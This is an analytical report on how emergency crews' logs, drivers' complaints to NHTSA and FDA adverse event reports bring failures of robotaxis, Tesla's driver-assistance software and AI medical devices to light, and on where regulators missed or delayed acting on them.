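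The fire department's reports mostly concerned cars that stopped in the wrong place or drove into emergency scenes. A reader could not have predicted from them how a car would behave with a person underneath it, as in the October crash. But the reports did give the state reasons to expect trouble between robotaxis and emergency crews, and that trouble continued after Cruise had gone.

### Austin's dashboard

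Austin's public dashboard combines reports from residents with those from police, fire and ambulance crews, and goes back to July 2023. According to Bray (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Update*, a working group helps to standardise the records, and the city looks for patterns in them and shares them with state and federal agencies.

Austin had received 73 reports of problems with robotaxis by December 2024, according to Axios' *Austin residents and first responders report issues with robotaxis*. Fire and police officials made 31 of them, and residents or other city employees made the rest. The Texas Tribune reported a total of 230 by early March 2026, and the Austin Chronicle reported 248 by the end of April. The city received about 175 reports in the roughly 16 months after December 2024, compared with 73 in the previous 17 months.

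It is hard to tell from that increase whether the cars had become worse. Of the first 73 reports, 53 concerned Cruise, which paused its operations at the end of 2023, and only 19 concerned Waymo. By August 2025, Waymo had expanded to more than 100 cars in Austin, and four other companies were driving there too. The reports are also unvalidated, and the total combines collisions and near misses with stalled cars.

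The log is more useful for finding types of failure that recur. Police lieutenant William White told city council members in April 2026 that officers had noticed since July 2023 that the cars struggled with people directing traffic, and obeyed traffic lights more reliably than they obeyed an officer waving them on. Axios described three such reports from one day in October 2024, when Austin had both a Formula 1 race and a big football game. In one, two uniformed officers with lights and sirens on could not get a Waymo to yield. San Francisco had told California in 2023 that the cars needed to respond better to officers directing traffic, so two cities had recorded the same weakness independently.

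Waymo told Axios in 2024 that it was aware of every incident reported to the city, and that its cars could stop when officers used appropriate hand signals. But its cars still had trouble with hand signals on 1 March 2026, when a gunman opened fire near a bar in downtown Austin. A Waymo stopped across a street and blocked an ambulance, which had to take another route. A few minutes later, four or five more Waymos held up a line of ambulances at an intersection. Firefighters and police tried for several minutes to wave them through, but the cars moved only after responders contacted Waymo's remote staff.

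The city's dispatch system automatically emails the companies about emergencies, and the city expects them to keep their cars at least 1,000 feet from the scene for an hour. An ambulance commander told the council members that Waymo's exclusion zone that night was much smaller.

Austin could complain about this but could not impose a penalty, because Texas bars cities from regulating these vehicles. Its police can file a complaint with a court over a traffic violation, and the city can issue parking citations, but neither power lets it decide whether or how a company operates. Waymo sent nobody to the April meeting, and said it had already given officials a "detailed and confidential overview" of the incident. In late May 2026 Texas began requiring companies to get authorisation from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which can suspend or revoke it. Austin's records could therefore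 lead to a sanction, but only if the state acts on them.

### Annoyance or danger

One could object that these logs record annoyance more than danger, and some entries do. An Austin resident complained that a parked Waymo's red lights shone through the bedroom blinds all night. A San Francisco crew reported that two Cruise cars blocked its way back from a call. The crew wasn't using its siren at the time, and human drivers had double-parked on the same street.

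Crashes involving these cars are also rare. The Texas Tribune compared Austin's 230 reports with the 15,872 vehicle crashes in Travis County in 2024. The city recorded two of those crashes as involving a self-driving car, but this is weak evidence because self-driving cars made up a tiny share of the county's traffic. A stronger figure comes from Waymo, which estimated in 2024 that its cars had 73% fewer injury-causing crashes over their first 22 million miles than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities.

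A car can delay an ambulance without hitting anything, so even a very low crash rate doesn't resolve the fire departments' complaint. Cruise's chief executive dismissed the problem in 2023 as "a 15-minute traffic delay". Nicholson pointed out that a fire can double in size in one minute. That July, a Cruise car had stopped in front of a burning apartment building full of people and blocked both places where a truck could set up its ladder. On 5 August, a Waymo parked between a fire engine and a burning car, and the crew had to carry a pressurised hose around it.

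The logs rarely contain evidence of resulting harm. Many entries describe hazards that led to none. A Cruise car kept Engine 5 from setting up a water supply in April 2023, but the call was a false alarm. Austin's emergency officials said that the blocking of the ambulance in March 2026 made no significant difference to patients, and a police officer had moved the car within two minutes of reaching it. A firefighter can time a delay but usually can't say whether it led to a death or the loss of a home. Finding out would require matching the reports to dispatch times, fire losses and hospital records.

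The logs seem to document real hazards along with many nuisances, but they provide little evidence of how often either leads to injury. Their totals would be more informative if each entry included whether an emergency was under way and how long the crew was delayed. Austin classed nearly 30% of its first 73 reports as near misses, and that share is a better guide to danger than the total.

### Who pays for the interruptions

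Firefighters also resent the work. Nicholson told the commission in 2023, "It is not our job to babysit their vehicles." Her department had to train separately for each company's cars, and the city argued that the companies, not taxpayers, should pay for its help in improving the cars. After the March shooting, Austin council member Paige Ellis called the time spent contacting Waymo a poor use of police and ambulance crews.

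Local News Matters observed that there is no easy way to calculate the cost of the roadside assistance San Francisco's police and firefighters have given Waymo. Parking violations are easier to price because the city can issue tickets for them. Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026) reports that Waymo received 4,178 tickets in 2025 and another 4,131 by 19 July 2026, with fines of nearly $1 million. The city had no comparable charge for a car that blocks a fire engine.

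In July 2026, San Francisco supervisor Connie Chan was preparing a fee to recover the city's costs when a driverless car impedes an emergency response or causes a false emergency report. By then the fire department had 31 internal documents about such incidents, ABC7 San Francisco reported. The period they covered is unclear, and the number can't be compared with the 55 from 2023. A deputy chief collects the documents and discusses them with the companies.

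Crews wrote the early forms to warn their superiors, and nobody outside the department had much reason to dispute them. If the reports were used to charge the company a fee, the company would have a reason to contest them and the city would have a financial reason to file more. Crews would need to record exact times and preferably video, which they can't easily do while fighting a fire.

### California's notice of noncompliance

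San Francisco told the state in 2023 that it lacked the tools to enforce traffic law against driverless cars. A human driver who failed to yield to a fire engine faced a $490 fine and a point on their licence. Since 1 July 2026, a police officer in California who sees a driverless car apparently break a traffic law can issue a notice of noncompliance to its manufacturer. The California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out the procedure.

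The officer can tell the car's remote operator that a notice is coming, then leave it in the car with the registration papers, hand it to a company representative at the scene, or deliver it to the company's address. The manufacturer has 72 hours to pass it to the DMV. If the officer believed the car's behaviour created a danger or a risk of injury to others, they can mark the notice for priority review, which cuts the deadline to 24 hours. A company that misses the deadline may have its permit restricted, suspended or revoked. The DMV reviews the incident, investigates if necessary and decides whether the company must correct anything, a state spokesperson said in the Miami Herald.

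The California notice fixes a weakness in the Austin school district's tickets, which Waymo could simply pay. The police officer's observation has to reach a regulator with power over the permit, and the priority mark separates dangerous violations from nuisances at the start. But the regulator receives the notice through the company accused in it. An officer must also see the violation or learn enough about it to allege one. Most firefighters are not peace officers under California law, so a crew whose hose is under a robotaxi would generally need the police to issue the notice.

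The new rules also address problems that San Francisco raised in 2023. Companies must answer emergency crews within 30 seconds. Local officials can order driverless cars out of an emergency area, and companies must direct their fleets to leave within two minutes, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Austin relies on the companies' cooperation to clear an emergency area. Companies in California must also report system failures, immobilised vehicles and miles driven. These reports would let the state calculate how often cars get stuck per mile, which San Francisco could not do, but they wouldn't show how often cars fail when they meet a fire engine.

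KQED (2026) reported that after more than 30 Waymos got stuck in a parking area at the Fourth of July fireworks, San Francisco's mayor wrote to the state that "regulating for typical conditions is no longer enough". On 30 September the governor signed a bill that sets further emergency response requirements for autonomous vehicle companies, according to SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

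No count of the notices issued since July appears to be public, so it is too early to say how often police use them or whether they change the cars' behaviour. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reported that the DMV restricted Waymo's permit on 11 November 2026, barring it from California's freeways and citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three Waymos had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and a motorist had filmed a Waymo trying to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. It is unclear whether any notices of noncompliance contributed to the decision.

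Waymo stressed that the incidents at the construction site had caused no collisions or injuries. The DMV acted anyway because the cars had kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrections and restrictions. Waymo then paused its freeway service in every other market, including Austin, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

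## Drivers' complaints and the US vehicle safety regulator

City logs and police notices mostly concern driverless cars. Far more American cars have software that steers and brakes while a person supervises. When that software makes a mistake without causing a crash, the driver may be the only witness outside the company. Drivers can report such mistakes to NHTSA, which, unlike Austin and San Francisco, can require a national recall. The agency has learned from these complaints about failures that companies did not have to report. But the complaints are useful only if someone at the agency recognises the failures they describe, and its record on that is mixed.

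### From a complaint to a recall

People complain by filing a form called a Vehicle Owner Questionnaire, either online or through a telephone hotline. Despite the name, they don't have to own the vehicle. They describe the problem in their own words, and NHTSA encourages them to have photographs, repair orders and police reports ready. NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020) explains that a complaint is much more useful if the person gives contact details and lets the agency share them with the manufacturer.

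NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation receives more than 6,000 complaints a month. Staff assigned to each manufacturer read the complaints about its vehicles every day. They also have information that manufacturers must submit, including injury and warranty claims, and they use reports from local governments, first responders and the press.

If a problem looks serious enough, the office opens a preliminary evaluation, which it aims to finish within 120 days. It usually asks the company for records. It may then upgrade the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed study that it aims to finish within a year. The office can close a case at either stage, or the case can lead to a recall, in which the manufacturer must offer owners a free repair or another remedy.

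Few complaints lead to a formal investigation. In 2019, NHTSA received 75,267 complaints, decided that 32,482 needed further review, and opened 88 investigations. It oversaw 966 recalls that year, partly because manufacturers often agree to a recall after informal discussions. The number of investigations therefore understates the influence of complaints, but these totals don't show how many recalls began with a complaint.

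NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot, a Tesla driver-assistance system, led Tesla to recall every vehicle equipped with it. Investigators concluded that Autopilot's controls and warnings were insufficient in some circumstances for a system that needs constant human supervision. After the recall, NHTSA closed its engineering analysis and opened a recall query into whether the remedy worked. It later opened a similar query into Waymo's school bus repair.

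An outsider who wants a decision can file a defect petition, which NHTSA must grant or deny within 120 days. In September 2026, a petitioner sent the agency links to three videos and alleged that Tesla's robotaxis were speeding in active school zones. The petition covers about 1,000 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026). A decision is due by 21 January 2027, but the agency has missed such deadlines by months before. According to an audit by the Transportation Department (DOT) Office of Inspector General, *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023), the agency took 331 days to tell one petitioner that it was granting a 2018 request and 695 days to deny another.

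### What complaints and crash reports each miss

The federal crash-reporting rule, NHTSA's Standing General Order, requires companies to report certain crashes involving driver-assistance systems or driverless cars. The agency's investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) shows how different these reports are from drivers' complaints. FSD can steer, stop at traffic lights and change lanes, but Tesla describes it as partial automation, which means the driver must pay attention throughout and remains responsible for obeying the law.

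On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE25012, of about 2.9 million Teslas after receiving reports of cars with FSD engaged running red lights and driving on the wrong side of the road. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents: 44 from complaints, 11 from crash reports under the order and three from the media. The table gives the types of violation NHTSA identified. Some reports describe more than one type, so the rows overlap.

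| Alleged behaviour | Complaints | Company crash reports | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a red light, or failing to stop fully or read the signal correctly | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entering opposing lanes or turning the wrong way onto a road | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Going straight from a turn-only lane, or turning from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |

Only three of the 44 complaints involved a crash. The order does not require the company to report cases where FSD starts to run a red light and the driver brakes in time, so without the other 41 complaints NHTSA would have had much less evidence of how the system behaves when nobody gets hurt. Some drivers also wrote that FSD had given no warning of what it was about to do, a detail that a crash report might not include.

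The three crashes described in complaints injured five people. NHTSA counted them separately from the 11 crashes that Tesla reported, so drivers may have reported some serious crashes that Tesla had not. Even then, Tesla would not necessarily have broken the rules, because the order doesn't cover every crash.

A complaint is also weaker evidence than a crash report because a driver facing a fine or a repair bill has a reason to blame the software, and may be mistaken about whether FSD was on. The car's logs can usually show whether it was on, but Tesla holds them.

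Complaints contributed nothing to another investigation of FSD. NHTSA opened it in October 2024 after Tesla reported four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. By March 2026 the agency had identified nine such crashes, one of them fatal, and upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. NHTSA's *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026), which lists the complaints in the case, has no entries. The agency suspects that FSD fails to detect when its cameras' view is impaired, and so doesn't warn the driver in time. Drivers can't easily observe this fault, and one who crashes in sun glare may blame the glare rather than FSD.

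Crash reports can also be slow to arrive and may miss some crashes. Tesla reported the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 on 27 June 2024, and the next day it began work on an update to the software that detects poor camera visibility, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). Preparing the report may have prompted that work, or one internal review may have led to both. Tesla also told investigators that limitations in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting.

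By October 2025 NHTSA was auditing Tesla's reporting because numerous reports had arrived several months or more after the crashes, according to its *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025). Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, drew attention to three more deadly crashes in the federal filings, but redactions in such records leave the public with even less information than the agency has.

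Companies may also receive many more complaints than the regulator does. NHTSA asked Tesla for its records on Smart Summon, a feature that lets owners move their cars remotely. According to a table NHTSA published, Tesla's first search of its files found 76 consumer complaints, while the agency had received four. A second search, in November 2025, found 61. Tesla had therefore received 15 to 19 complaints for every one that reached NHTSA. The ratio could be quite different for FSD, since people may be more inclined to tell a regulator about a car running a red light than about a scrape in a car park.

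### The intersection in Joppa

In at least some of the red-light crashes, the car appeared to stop completely and then drive into the intersection while the light was still red. Tesla generally responds to concerns about FSD by saying that the driver must supervise it and be ready to intervene. NHTSA agrees that the driver is legally responsible, but it is investigating whether FSD sometimes acts too unexpectedly for supervision to work. A driver whose car has stopped correctly at a red light has little reason to expect it to move before the light changes, and may have only a moment to react if it does.

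Several of the incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland. Before opening the investigation, NHTSA worked with the Maryland Transportation Authority and the state police, and concluded that the problem "may be repeatable". A confused driver or a passing signal fault could explain one report of a Tesla running a red light, but several reports from the same intersection are harder to explain that way. The shared location also gives engineers a place to look for the cause.

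NHTSA has not said what each agency contributed. Maryland's officials may have noticed the pattern or confirmed one that federal investigators had already found in the reports. Either way, officials who knew the intersection helped NHTSA treat the reports as a possible fault in the system.

NHTSA wrote that Tesla has since acted to address the problem at that intersection. Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026) reports that Tesla changed its software for that one location. Such a change would protect people in Joppa, but if the cause was the way FSD interprets a certain arrangement of lights, the same failure could still happen at similar intersections. The change would also make the fault harder to reproduce where investigators knew to look. NHTSA later asked Tesla which version of its map data each car had been using and what modifications the company had made. The answers should show how local the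 repair was.

### The state of the investigation

By 3 December 2025, NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 company crash reports and four media reports. News of the investigation probably prompted some of the 18 additional complaints, so the increase does not mean that FSD had become worse.

That day the agency sent Tesla a long demand for data, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). The agency asked how many miles cars had driven with FSD engaged and how many complaints Tesla had received. For each crash, it asked for Tesla's view of whether an attentive driver could have intervened and a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation, including how FSD had classified the traffic signal. Its definition of the alleged defect also covered violations at railway crossings.

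The mileage figures would help NHTSA calculate a rate of violations, though it would still have to allow for unreported ones. The figures are also relevant to Tesla's claim that FSD is much safer than human driving. In June 2026, Senator Markey's office (2026) wrote to NHTSA, citing a Reuters investigation of Tesla's safety statistics and warning of "dangerous gaps" in the agency's data.

Tesla was slow to answer. In January it told NHTSA that a keyword search had left 8,313 records to check by hand, many of them unrelated to traffic violations, and that it could check about 300 a day. After identifying the relevant incidents, it expected to process ten a week in the detail NHTSA wanted. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 February to answer most of the questions, and Tesla said it expected to ask for more time. At ten a week, processing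 the 80 reports NHTSA already had would take about eight weeks. If only 5% of the 8,313 records were separate relevant incidents, processing those would take more than nine months. In March, NHTSA gave Tesla until 13 April to describe its own analyses of the problem and any changes it had made.

The agency and the company had met several times about the case by April, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). On 2 September 2026 the case was still a preliminary evaluation and had not led to a recall, Sina reported. By then it had been open for 330 days, nearly three times the agency's target. The investigation of crashes in poor visibility took 17 months to reach the next stage, so the delay doesn't indicate that the evidence is weak.

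The complaints described a type of failure that Tesla already knew about. Fortune (2023) reported that Tesla recalled about 363,000 vehicles with an earlier version, FSD Beta, in February 2023, after NHTSA's own tests found "insufficient adherence to traffic safety laws". Tesla planned to correct the software with an update, but Raj Rajkumar, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, doubted that an update could fix all the problems. The later complaints suggest that FSD still broke traffic laws in some situations after the recall, although the specific faults may be new. Like the school bus cameras in Austin, drivers were most useful for checking whether the developer's fix had worked.

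### A state trooper and the General Motors ignition switch

NHTSA overlooked a correct outside finding in a case involving an ordinary mechanical part, the General Motors (GM) ignition switch. Starting in February 2014, GM recalled 8.7 million vehicles because the switch could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving. This shut off the engine and disabled the power steering, power brakes and air bags. More than 110 deaths have been linked to the defect. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015) describes what NHTSA had received before the recall.

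The first complaints came more than ten years earlier. In September 2003, the driver of a Saturn Ion reported that the engine had cut out three times when a knee hit the keys, twice at 65 mph on a freeway. NHTSA's contractors filed the complaint under "headlights" and "unknown or other". In June 2005, the owner of a Chevrolet Cobalt wrote to the agency about a similar problem, correctly identified the ignition switch as the cause, and called it "a safety/recall issue if there ever was one".

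In February 2007, the Wisconsin State Patrol completed its reconstruction of a fatal crash in which a 2005 Cobalt hit trees and its air bags did not deploy. A trooper made the connection that NHTSA needed, concluding that the key had probably turned to the "accessory" position before the impact and that this had prevented the air bags from working. The trooper had also searched the public complaints on NHTSA's website and found five about Cobalt ignitions turning off while people were driving, three of which mentioned a knee or leg touching the ignition or key chain.

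GM sent NHTSA the report that June. In the accompanying data, GM classified the crash as involving none of the vehicle systems on the regulator's list, although the trooper had named both the switch and the air bags. Two NHTSA employees reviewed the documents, but neither recorded the trooper's conclusion. One of them, an air bag investigator, noticed from the car's data recorder that the power had been in "accessory" mode, but decided that the air bags had failed to deploy because of the long delay between the first and last impacts. Officials later told the inspector general that they had been unsure when these air bags were supposed to deploy.

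In November 2007, the defects office considered investigating air bag failures in the Cobalt and the Ion, but decided against it and did not document why. The employee responsible for monitoring the issue left in 2008, and nobody took over. GM recalled the cars seven years after the trooper's report.

The trooper's finding was correct and reached the right agency, but nobody who read it there recognised what it meant. NHTSA needed someone who knew that the position of a key could disable an air bag, or who would have telephoned the trooper to ask. Encouraging more people to complain would not have solved this, since NHTSA received 9,266 complaints about the affected vehicles from 2003 until the recall, including 72 that reported injuries.

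### How the agency screened complaints

The system that the inspector general examined in 2015 made such mistakes likely. One employee did the first review of every complaint, about 330 each working day, and took seconds to decide on each. Other duties took up roughly half of that employee's day. About 10% of complaints went on to eight screeners who were more specialised, and nothing ensured that anyone would look at the rest again.

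Setting aside most complaints may be reasonable, because many concern minor matters such as sharp door edges. But a complaint that seems minor alone can still be useful later if someone searches for similar ones. Four of the eight specialised screeners said they didn't consistently search all the complaints, in some cases because it took too long. Poor data would also have made searching harder. The first screener estimated that 50% to 75% of complaints named the wrong part of the vehicle, and that a quarter lacked enough information to identify a safety concern. People filing complaints had to choose from a list of 18 types of part and could not attach photographs or police reports. Three of the screeners who handled air bag incidents had no training in air bags.

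The inspector general also criticised the agency's statistical tests, but the agency used them mainly on data from manufacturers. Better tests would not have helped the air bag investigator understand the trooper's report.

NHTSA began to reorganise the defects office in 2016, assigning staff to manufacturers instead of vehicle systems. This should help with faults like the ignition switch, because the same people now read complaints about a company's stalling engines and its air bags. In 2019 the agency found that 43% of complaints needed further review, compared with the 10% that the first screener had passed on a few years earlier. The two percentages may not be directly comparable, but more complaints seem to have been getting a second look. By October 2025 the office also had an Advanced and Emerging Technologies Division, whose staff identified Tesla's late crash reports.

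The inspector general's 2023 audit found that the office was still slow and disorganised. Its main divisions grew from 54 employees in 2016 to 88 in 2021, but it opened 17 preliminary evaluations a year, compared with 18 before. Of 27 investigations from 2018 and 2019 that the auditors sampled, 26 missed their time targets, and the preliminary evaluations had been open for an average of 617 days. Cases from 2021 averaged 296 days, though half of that year's small sample were still open.

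The office was also supposed to score potential defects so that staff could deal with the most dangerous first. The auditors found no score in 41% of its records, including some that alleged fires and fuel leaks. Staff said the delays occurred because they had received far more correspondence than usual, they had to wait for manufacturers to respond, and their leaders wanted time to word petition denials tactfully. Managers also argued that being thorough takes time. Few investigations need not mean few recalls, since the agency can often persuade manufacturers to act without one, but this doesn't explain the missing scores.

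Slow investigations are a particular problem for software, because the developer may change it several times before investigators finish. Tesla issued six updates to address problems with Smart Summon. NHTSA then closed its investigation, saying that incidents were infrequent and minor. It added that closing the case "does not constitute a finding that a safety-related defect does not exist", according to Electrek, an electric vehicle news site. Quick updates may have protected owners sooner than a recall would have. But after an update, an old complaint may describe software that no car still runs, so investigators need the version number as well as the driver's account. Drivers may not know the version number, and in the FSD case NHTSA had to ask Tesla for it.

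## Reports to the FDA about medical devices that use AI

Makers of medical devices and the hospitals that use them are legally required to report certain problems, whereas NHTSA learns of many software faults only when a driver chooses to complain. The FDA publishes the medical device reports in its MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience) database. These reports have drawn attention to some failures of AI devices, but manufacturers write most of them, and the reports seldom show whether the AI was at fault. A slow decline in a device's accuracy may never be reported.

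### Who must report, and by when

Manufacturers normally have 30 days to report a death, serious injury or dangerous malfunction to the FDA, according to *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). They have five days if they have to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health.

| Who reports | What they must report | To whom | Deadline |
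|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause either if repeated | FDA | 30 days, or 5 for urgent risks |
| Hospitals and other user facilities | Deaths | FDA and the manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Hospitals and other user facilities | Serious injuries | The manufacturer, or FDA if they don't know who that is | 10 working days |
| Patients, doctors and other volunteers | Nothing | FDA, if they choose to report | None |

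Some hospitals report malfunctions that they don't have to report. The FDA treats these reports much like voluntary ones and leaves most fields of the main public record blank for both (FDA, *MDR Data Files*). The agency also runs MedSun, a network of more than 300 clinical facilities that report device problems through a secure website and help the agency understand them (FDA, 2026).

These duties don't cover software that the law does not count as a medical device. Congress excluded some programs that recommend treatments to health professionals, provided the professional can review the basis for the advice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). As of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device that uses generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. The reports it receives about AI devices therefore mostly concern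 narrower systems, such as programs that analyse scans or heart signals.

Hospitals file few of the reports on AI devices. Of 266 reports about machine-learning devices that reached MAUDE between January 2015 and October 2021, manufacturers filed 241, voluntary reporters 14, and hospitals and other facilities 11, or about 4%. That share understates how often hospitals notice a problem, because a hospital that tells the manufacturer about an injury has met its reporting duty, and the manufacturer then reports to the FDA. As a result, the agency usually receives the manufacturer's account of what went wrong.

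Many problems with medical devices are never reported. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled surveys of health professionals about medical devices of all kinds. About 45% had come across an adverse event involving a device, but only about 17% had ever reported one. Both figures are imprecise because results varied widely between surveys.

People who do report problems may get little response from the FDA. *A Machine Learning Algorithm to Predict Medical Device Recall* describes clinicians who told manufacturers and the FDA about repeated safety problems with catheters and other devices that go into blood vessels. Manufacturers adopted some of the changes the clinicians suggested, but to the clinicians' knowledge, the FDA replied only with written acknowledgments.

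### MAUDE and its replacement

On 11 March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), a single public database intended to replace seven older ones, including MAUDE. The old databases together received about six million reports a year, on products from vaccines to animal food, and cost about $37 million a year to run. The agency planned to add device reports by the end of May and to publish new ones in real time.

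*Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a note by the law firm Morgan Lewis, points out that the new system does not change who must report. The system should make old reports easier to find, because it covers device events back to 1986, while MAUDE's public search covers about a decade.

The move to AEMS seems to have taken longer than planned. In July, The Capitol Forum's *Maude Monthly* (2026) still described MAUDE as a working database with monthly updates. The FDA's data page listed 1.4 million device records for 2026 but still described the move as upcoming.

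Faster publication could help hospitals notice a cluster of reports sooner, but it won't add details that nobody recorded. The public device file has columns for the lot number, the expiration date, the device's age and whether anyone returned it to the manufacturer, but no separate column for the software version. The FDA also removes the identities of the reporter and the facility before publication, so an outside researcher usually can't tell whether five similar reports came from the same hospital or different ones. If a hospital, a distributor, a manufacturer and a volunteer all report the same event, the database contains four records of it.

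### What the reports on AI devices describe

Reports about medical software used to be rare. MAUDE received 5.1 million reports from 2015 to 2019, and *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* found that only 215 of them, about one in 24,000, were about software that works as a medical device by itself. That count leaves out software built into machines.

Reports about AI devices often describe a failure in a part of the device other than the AI. Of the 266 reports from 2015 to 2021, 203 described a device that failed to capture any data, usually because of a physical fault such as a broken component, overheating or a scanner arm that moved without a command. Only 25 described errors in the algorithm. One model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of the 266 reports.

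Babic and colleagues studied a larger set, matching 823 AI devices with 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products accounted for 63% of the reports. One, with 319 reports, was a bioMérieux system that identifies microorganisms in laboratory samples. Most of its reports described misidentifications, many apparently due to gaps in the reference profiles it compares samples with. The other, with 275, was DarioHealth's blood glucose monitor, for which users mainly reported incorrect readings. User mistakes, such as using an expired test strip, caused some of these.

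These totals do not show that the two products were unsafe. Nobody knows how often people used them compared with the other devices, and their manufacturers may have been more diligent about reporting. A low total also does not show that a device is safe. The WAVE Clinical Platform, which lets staff monitor patients remotely, had only two reports, but in both it had failed to send emergency alerts to the people who should have received them.

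The totals also depend on which devices researchers count as AI. Many blood glucose meters, for example, contain no machine learning and only supply readings to separate software that does. The FDA compiles a list of AI devices from public documents but says the list is incomplete.

Reports on AI devices leave out basic facts more often than device reports in general. Babic and colleagues found that 73% of the AI device reports did not indicate whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% of reports on all devices. The date of the event was missing from 32%, compared with 22%. None of the AI device reports gave the location of the event. The form groups the location with other questions about the facility, so a manufacturer filing by itself may routinely leave it blank.

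An event's label can also be misleading. Two of the 943 reports recorded a death, and both people who died were DarioHealth users. In one case the family said the death was unrelated to the device, and in the other nothing indicated that the device was involved.

Babic and colleagues also object to the "injury" label on a report about HeartFlow, a company that analyses heart scans. A patient received a negative result, later developed serious chest pain, and needed urgent treatment after another scan showed the result was wrong. Babic and colleagues consider the label inaccurate because HeartFlow traced the error to an analyst, not its software. But the FDA's definition of a reportable event includes user error, and the patient received a wrong result either way.

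Leaving out human errors would also remove some of the most harmful cases. Only 18 of the 266 earlier reports mainly concerned how people used the device, but 10 of those involved harm, compared with 33 of the other 248. Five of the 18 concerned people who had a heart attack while a consumer heart monitor showed a normal rhythm. The monitor could detect certain rhythm disorders but not heart attacks, so the manufacturer attributed the events to misuse. At least one person had delayed seeking care because of the reading.

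A more recent count, in Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's AI list. At least 115, or 8%, mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. The true share may be higher, because a doctor who sees a wrong measurement may not know that software produced it.

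### Late and bundled reports

A manufacturer's report is useful as a warning only if it arrives promptly and describes what happened. For about two decades, the FDA let some companies send quarterly spreadsheets instead of a separate report for each event. It ended that programme in 2019. But it continued to allow summary reports through exemptions it did not make public, according to a study in the medical journal *The BMJ* described in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026).

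The study found that 57% of these reports described an adverse event without identifying any problem with the device or its use. In 38%, the manufacturer selected "insufficient information" as the device problem. Another 11% wrongly stated that they covered a single event, so anyone counting events would miss nearly 12,000 of them. These figures cover medical devices in general. Companies may also report late until someone checks. The Capitol Forum reported that Medline, a medical supplier, filed hundreds of late reports after the FDA began scrutinising it.

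*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that 552 of 903 AI devices qualified for some form of summary reporting, which lets manufacturers group certain malfunctions together. The paper didn't report how many manufacturers did so. Grouping saves work when the same part breaks repeatedly in a well-understood way. It is riskier for software, because a sudden rise in failures after an update is much harder to see if the individual events are missing or undated.

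### The TruDi navigation system

TruDi helps surgeons track their instruments inside a patient's head during sinus operations. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning to it in 2021, about three years after it went on the market. Reuters found that the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury before the change. The FDA has since received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, and at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the injuries allegedly occurred after TruDi showed surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. One surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull.

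Two patients who had strokes after operations in June 2022 and May 2023 have sued in Texas. Each alleges that the surgeon damaged a carotid artery, which supplies blood to the brain, and that TruDi's AI contributed. According to one lawsuit, TruDi "misled and misdirected" the surgeon. The other alleges that Acclarent rushed the AI to market and aimed for "only 80% accuracy for some of this new technology". Reuters could not verify these claims, and a court order prevented it from seeing some of the supporting records.

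Acclarent denies the allegations in both lawsuits. Integra LifeSciences, which bought the company in 2024, told Reuters that the FDA reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" during an operation in which something went wrong. It also said that no credible evidence links TruDi or its AI to the injuries.

Integra is right about what a single report can prove, and the FDA gives a similar warning. But the limits of a single report don't explain why reports about TruDi rose from roughly three a year to about 25. Part of the increase may reflect more reporting in general. The number of device records in the FDA's data files roughly doubled, from an average of about 1.3 million a year for 2018 to 2020 to 2.7 million a year for 2022 to 2025, while reports about TruDi rose about ninefold.

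Wider use could account for much of the rest. A device in its first three years may have few users, and Reuters gave no count of operations before or after the change. The lawsuits may also have prompted reports, and the FDA sometimes receives several about one incident. The same surgeon, a paid consultant to Acclarent, operated in both stroke cases, which makes it harder to separate the device's contribution from other causes.

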